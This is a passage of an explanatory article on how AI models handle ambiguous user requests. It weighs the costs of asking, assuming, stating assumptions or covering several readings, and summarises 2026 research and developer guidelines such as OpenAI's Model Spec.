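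This version treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Someone who eats cheese can eat a menu without it, but a vegan can't eat a cheese soufflé. If a needlessly strict menu costs only 3, assuming the strict reading has an expected cost of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, compared with 3 for assuming the common one. A model that had to guess should therefore guess the less likely reading. The full formula adds up the cost of every possible mistake:

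cost of acting on reading i = the sum over all readings j of P(j) × L(i, j)

Here P(j) is the probability that the user meant j, and L(i, j) is the cost of acting on i when they did.

The menu request also leaves open the number of guests, the budget and any allergies. Covering every combination soon becomes impractical. If each of these three details had only two options, the model would have to write eight menus, but it could ask about all three details in three questions. Even three questions may be too many if the answers would hardly change the menu.

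### Stating the assumption

A model can also adopt a reading and tell the user, for instance by writing "These dishes contain eggs and dairy" at the top of the menu. The user can then correct a mistake before buying the ingredients. The expected cost is

s + (1 − p) × (d × k + (1 − d) × L)

where s is the cost of reading the note, d is the chance that a user with the wrong menu notices in time, and k is the cost of putting it right. If s is 0.1, d is 90 per cent and k is 2, the expected cost is 0.1 + 0.3 × (1.8 + 1) = 0.94, slightly less than the cost of a question. If only half of these users notice, it rises to 1.9 and asking is clearly better.

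A stated assumption works best when users can easily see it and reverse any mistake. A model can carry out "Archive newsletters" and then list what it moved, because the user can move a message back. If the request is "Delete newsletters" and deletion is permanent, a list afterwards won't help the user recover anything, so the model should ask about doubtful messages first.

### What happens when nobody asks

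Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, measured how much missing details matter in real questions. They collected 653 questions posted with pictures on Korean websites, such as "How do I remove this?" beside a photograph of a ceiling fitting. A language model rewrote each question to include what the poster had left out, and people checked the rewrites. The researchers then scored models' answers to both versions against a checklist.

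All six models tested on the rewritten questions scored higher than on the originals, by about 8 to 22 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 went from 48.0 to 57.6 per cent, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano went from 21.2 to 43.0 per cent. With web search, GPT-5 scored only about 55.6 per cent on the original questions, so searching helped less than supplying the missing details.

Some of the gain probably came because the rewrites explained the picture, rather than because they stated more clearly what the poster wanted. For example, one rewrite of a question about "those 3 baby dragons" named the video game they came from, which the poster may have expected readers to recognise. The researchers had also removed questions that earlier models answered well, so the gain on everyday questions could be smaller.

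*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong et al., 2026) studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. It first examined how three junior researchers revised their questions after an unsatisfactory report. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first. The most common addition was the scope, such as a period or a population, followed by a technical term and a preference about the answer.

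The team then removed or blurred these kinds of information in questions from three test sets and scored the resulting reports on how well they answered the complete question. One question asked about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with an inhaled drug. When the question didn't mention surgery, the report was mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some omissions did not lower the score. For example, a report on how a drug treats eczema scored just as well when the question no longer specified moderate-to-severe cases.

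The table shows the results on one test set when the researchers removed all the important details at once.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, details removed | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 79% | 29% | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 61% | 22% | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 84% | 33% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

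The agents mostly didn't choose between assuming and asking, because they didn't detect that anything was missing. When they did detect a gap, they usually stated an assumption, although GPT-5.4 asked more often than it assumed on this test set. On another set, DR Tulu stated an assumption for 51 per cent of the stripped questions and asked for clarification on 1 per cent. The citations supported the reports' claims about as often as before the questions were stripped, so checking the sources wouldn't have shown a user that the report answered a different question.

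Stating an assumption didn't protect the quality of the report. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed any gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, which would lower the scores of those reports whatever the agent did next. The scores also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, since no user was there to read it and reply (d is zero in the formula above). The study is good evidence that stating an assumption doesn't by itself prevent a loss of quality, but it doesn't test whether doing so helps a user get a better second report.

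### Learning what to ask

A question is worth asking only if the answer improves the response. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the best response after the answer, minus that of the best response without it. In the menu example, the best response without a question or a note covers both readings and has a penalty of 2. A response after a clear answer has no penalty, so the answer is worth 2, while asking the question has a penalty of 1. The paper's own example is a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, a question about the table is worth more than a question about the food.

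Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask clarifying questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into an ordinary request. The model questioned a simulated user, another language model that knew the full description, and then wrote its own description of the picture. Training rewarded it for the share of hidden details it recovered.

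The untrained model recovered 14.8 per cent of the hidden details by guessing alone. With one question for each hidden detail, it recovered 27.7 per cent, only about 13 percentage points more, while the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent. The cost rule assumes that an answer resolves the ambiguity, but a poor question takes up the user's time and leaves most of the risk in place.

The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop. When it could end the questioning itself, it asked too few questions and recovered less. This isn't surprising, because it didn't control the number of questions during training, so it wasn't trained to judge when another one was worthwhile.

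In a further test, 76 people used the model in 456 sessions. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it and answered questions for as long as they wanted. The trained model helped them match the photograph better than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. But these participants had a target in front of them, so most questions had a right answer. Someone who types "Draw a lion" may have no opinion about the lion's posture until they see one. For that user, a quick first picture could be an easier way to find out what they want than a list of questions.

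### Several answers at once

Covering several readings in one response saves the user from having to clarify the request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* gives the example of a film database request, "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. A good response states both readings and gives a database query for each.

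The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to respond this way. For ambiguous questions, the reward was the share of valid answers that the model found. For clear questions, it was the share of the model's answers that were right, so extra readings lowered the reward. The training data contained answers but no explanations of the readings. Even so, human judges found that about 90 per cent of the readings the model wrote fitted the answers beside them.

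The trained model found every valid answer for 61.0 per cent of ambiguous questions about short passages. The same model with instructions but no training did so for 45.5 per cent, and a model almost sixty times as large, also without the training, did so for at most 50.4 per cent. For ambiguous database requests, the figures were 74.1, 3.8 and at most 18.3 per cent respectively.

The trained model also treated clear questions as ambiguous. For clear questions about a passage, only 40.7 per cent of the answers it listed were correct, although the right answer was usually among them. The researchers argue that extra readings are better than a silent mistake when safety is at stake. For everyday questions, users might prefer an occasional mistake to reading two or three irrelevant answers each time.

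Whether a model can cover several readings also depends on what the user asks for. A model can send two pictures of lions, one with a mane and one without, but it can't both archive a message and leave it in the inbox. The paper suggests that asking for clarification may work better when a question has more than about five readings.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, so a model should start from the words of a request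 even when it looks beyond them.

The new version also has a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of a user's intentions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If a user mentioned last week that they had given up eggs and milk, the model might not need to ask about the menu. The model still has to be discreet. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and later asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message shouldn't mention the pregnancy.

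In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the advice that a model should cover all the readings of an unclear request if it can, ask for clarification as needed, and check with users who might not stand by a request on reflection. The Spec criticises both models that follow instructions only literally and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, a model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

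This advice differs from the cost rule in preferring to cover several readings when possible. In the menu example, covering both diets is possible but takes twice as much effort as asking. The preference makes most sense when covering takes only a sentence, such as "use oat milk for a vegan version" in a recipe. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

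Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the contrast has widened. An approach based on character presumably leaves decisions such as whether to ask about eggs to the model's sense of what a considerate helper would do. The difference may be small in practice for requests like this, because "clarification as needed" also leaves the model to judge when to ask.

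Such documents describe how developers want their models to behave rather than how the models actually behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### When other people bear the cost

The user who asks for a vegetarian menu may be a host who eats meat. If the menu is wrong, the guests go hungry, so L has to include the harm to them as well as the host's embarrassment. The host may not know whether the guests eat eggs. If the host has to phone six people to answer the model's question, the burden of asking might be 4 instead of 1, and covering both diets becomes the best option.

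OpenAI's values support considering burdens on people other than the user. As Newsroom America describes those values, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. This description doesn't specify how heavily a model should weigh burdens on others against the user's convenience.

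Stereotypes are a harder case. A user who asks for a picture of a nurse may be equally happy with a man or a woman. Either choice then carries no loss for the user, while a question carries a loss of 1, so the rule favours assuming. If a picture that repeats the stereotype carries a loss of even 0.01 for other people, the model should choose the other picture. Harm to others can thus change what the model should assume without making a question worthwhile. But if only one of the two suits the picture's purpose, the user's loss from getting the other is far greater than 0.01.

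However, that figure can't be a fixed amount per picture, because the harm depends on how varied all the model's pictures are. The model can't calculate this harm for a single request, so the developer's rule for varying results across users has to deal with it. Nobody has measured the harm either. Glickman and Sharot measured how far AI-made pictures shifted people's choices, but not how much harm the shift does.

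### When the model misjudges the readings

Suppose a question does 1 unit of harm and a wrong assumption does 10. If a model estimates that 95 per cent of users accept eggs and dairy when only 70 per cent do, it will put the expected harm of assuming at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and won't ask, although the true figure is 0.3 × 10 = 3. The opposite error does less harm. If the model estimates 70 per cent when the true share is 95 per cent, it asks a question that does 1 unit of harm when assuming would have done 0.5 on average. When the estimate is uncertain and a wrong assumption would be serious, the model should therefore lean towards asking.

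How often a model answers with a particular reading is a poor guide to these probabilities. Under the formula for preference training in *Verbalized Sampling*, with γ set to 5, a reading that 70 per cent of users intend would appear in 98.6 per cent of the model's answers. If the model took that figure for the share of users, it would estimate the expected loss from assuming at 0.14 instead of 3. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* likewise found that sampling many answers to an ambiguous question didn't reveal its different readings.

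The probability also has to be about people who send this particular request, not vegetarians in general. Many users who want no eggs or dairy will write "vegan", which makes the strict reading of "vegetarian" less likely. The user's country also matters, because many Indian vegetarians drink milk but avoid eggs, a third reading missing from the menu example.

If a model never considers a reading, it in effect gives that reading a probability of zero, so the rule can't lead it to ask about it. This was the usual failure among the research agents. Models often make mistakes even when their task is to look for missing information. Huang and colleagues chose their question-sorting model from ten candidates, and the best was right only 71 per cent of the time on a set where guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

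Developers could improve these estimates by having the model occasionally ask a random sample of users what they meant, even when it would not otherwise ask. The answers would show how common each reading is, and some would reveal readings the model had missed.
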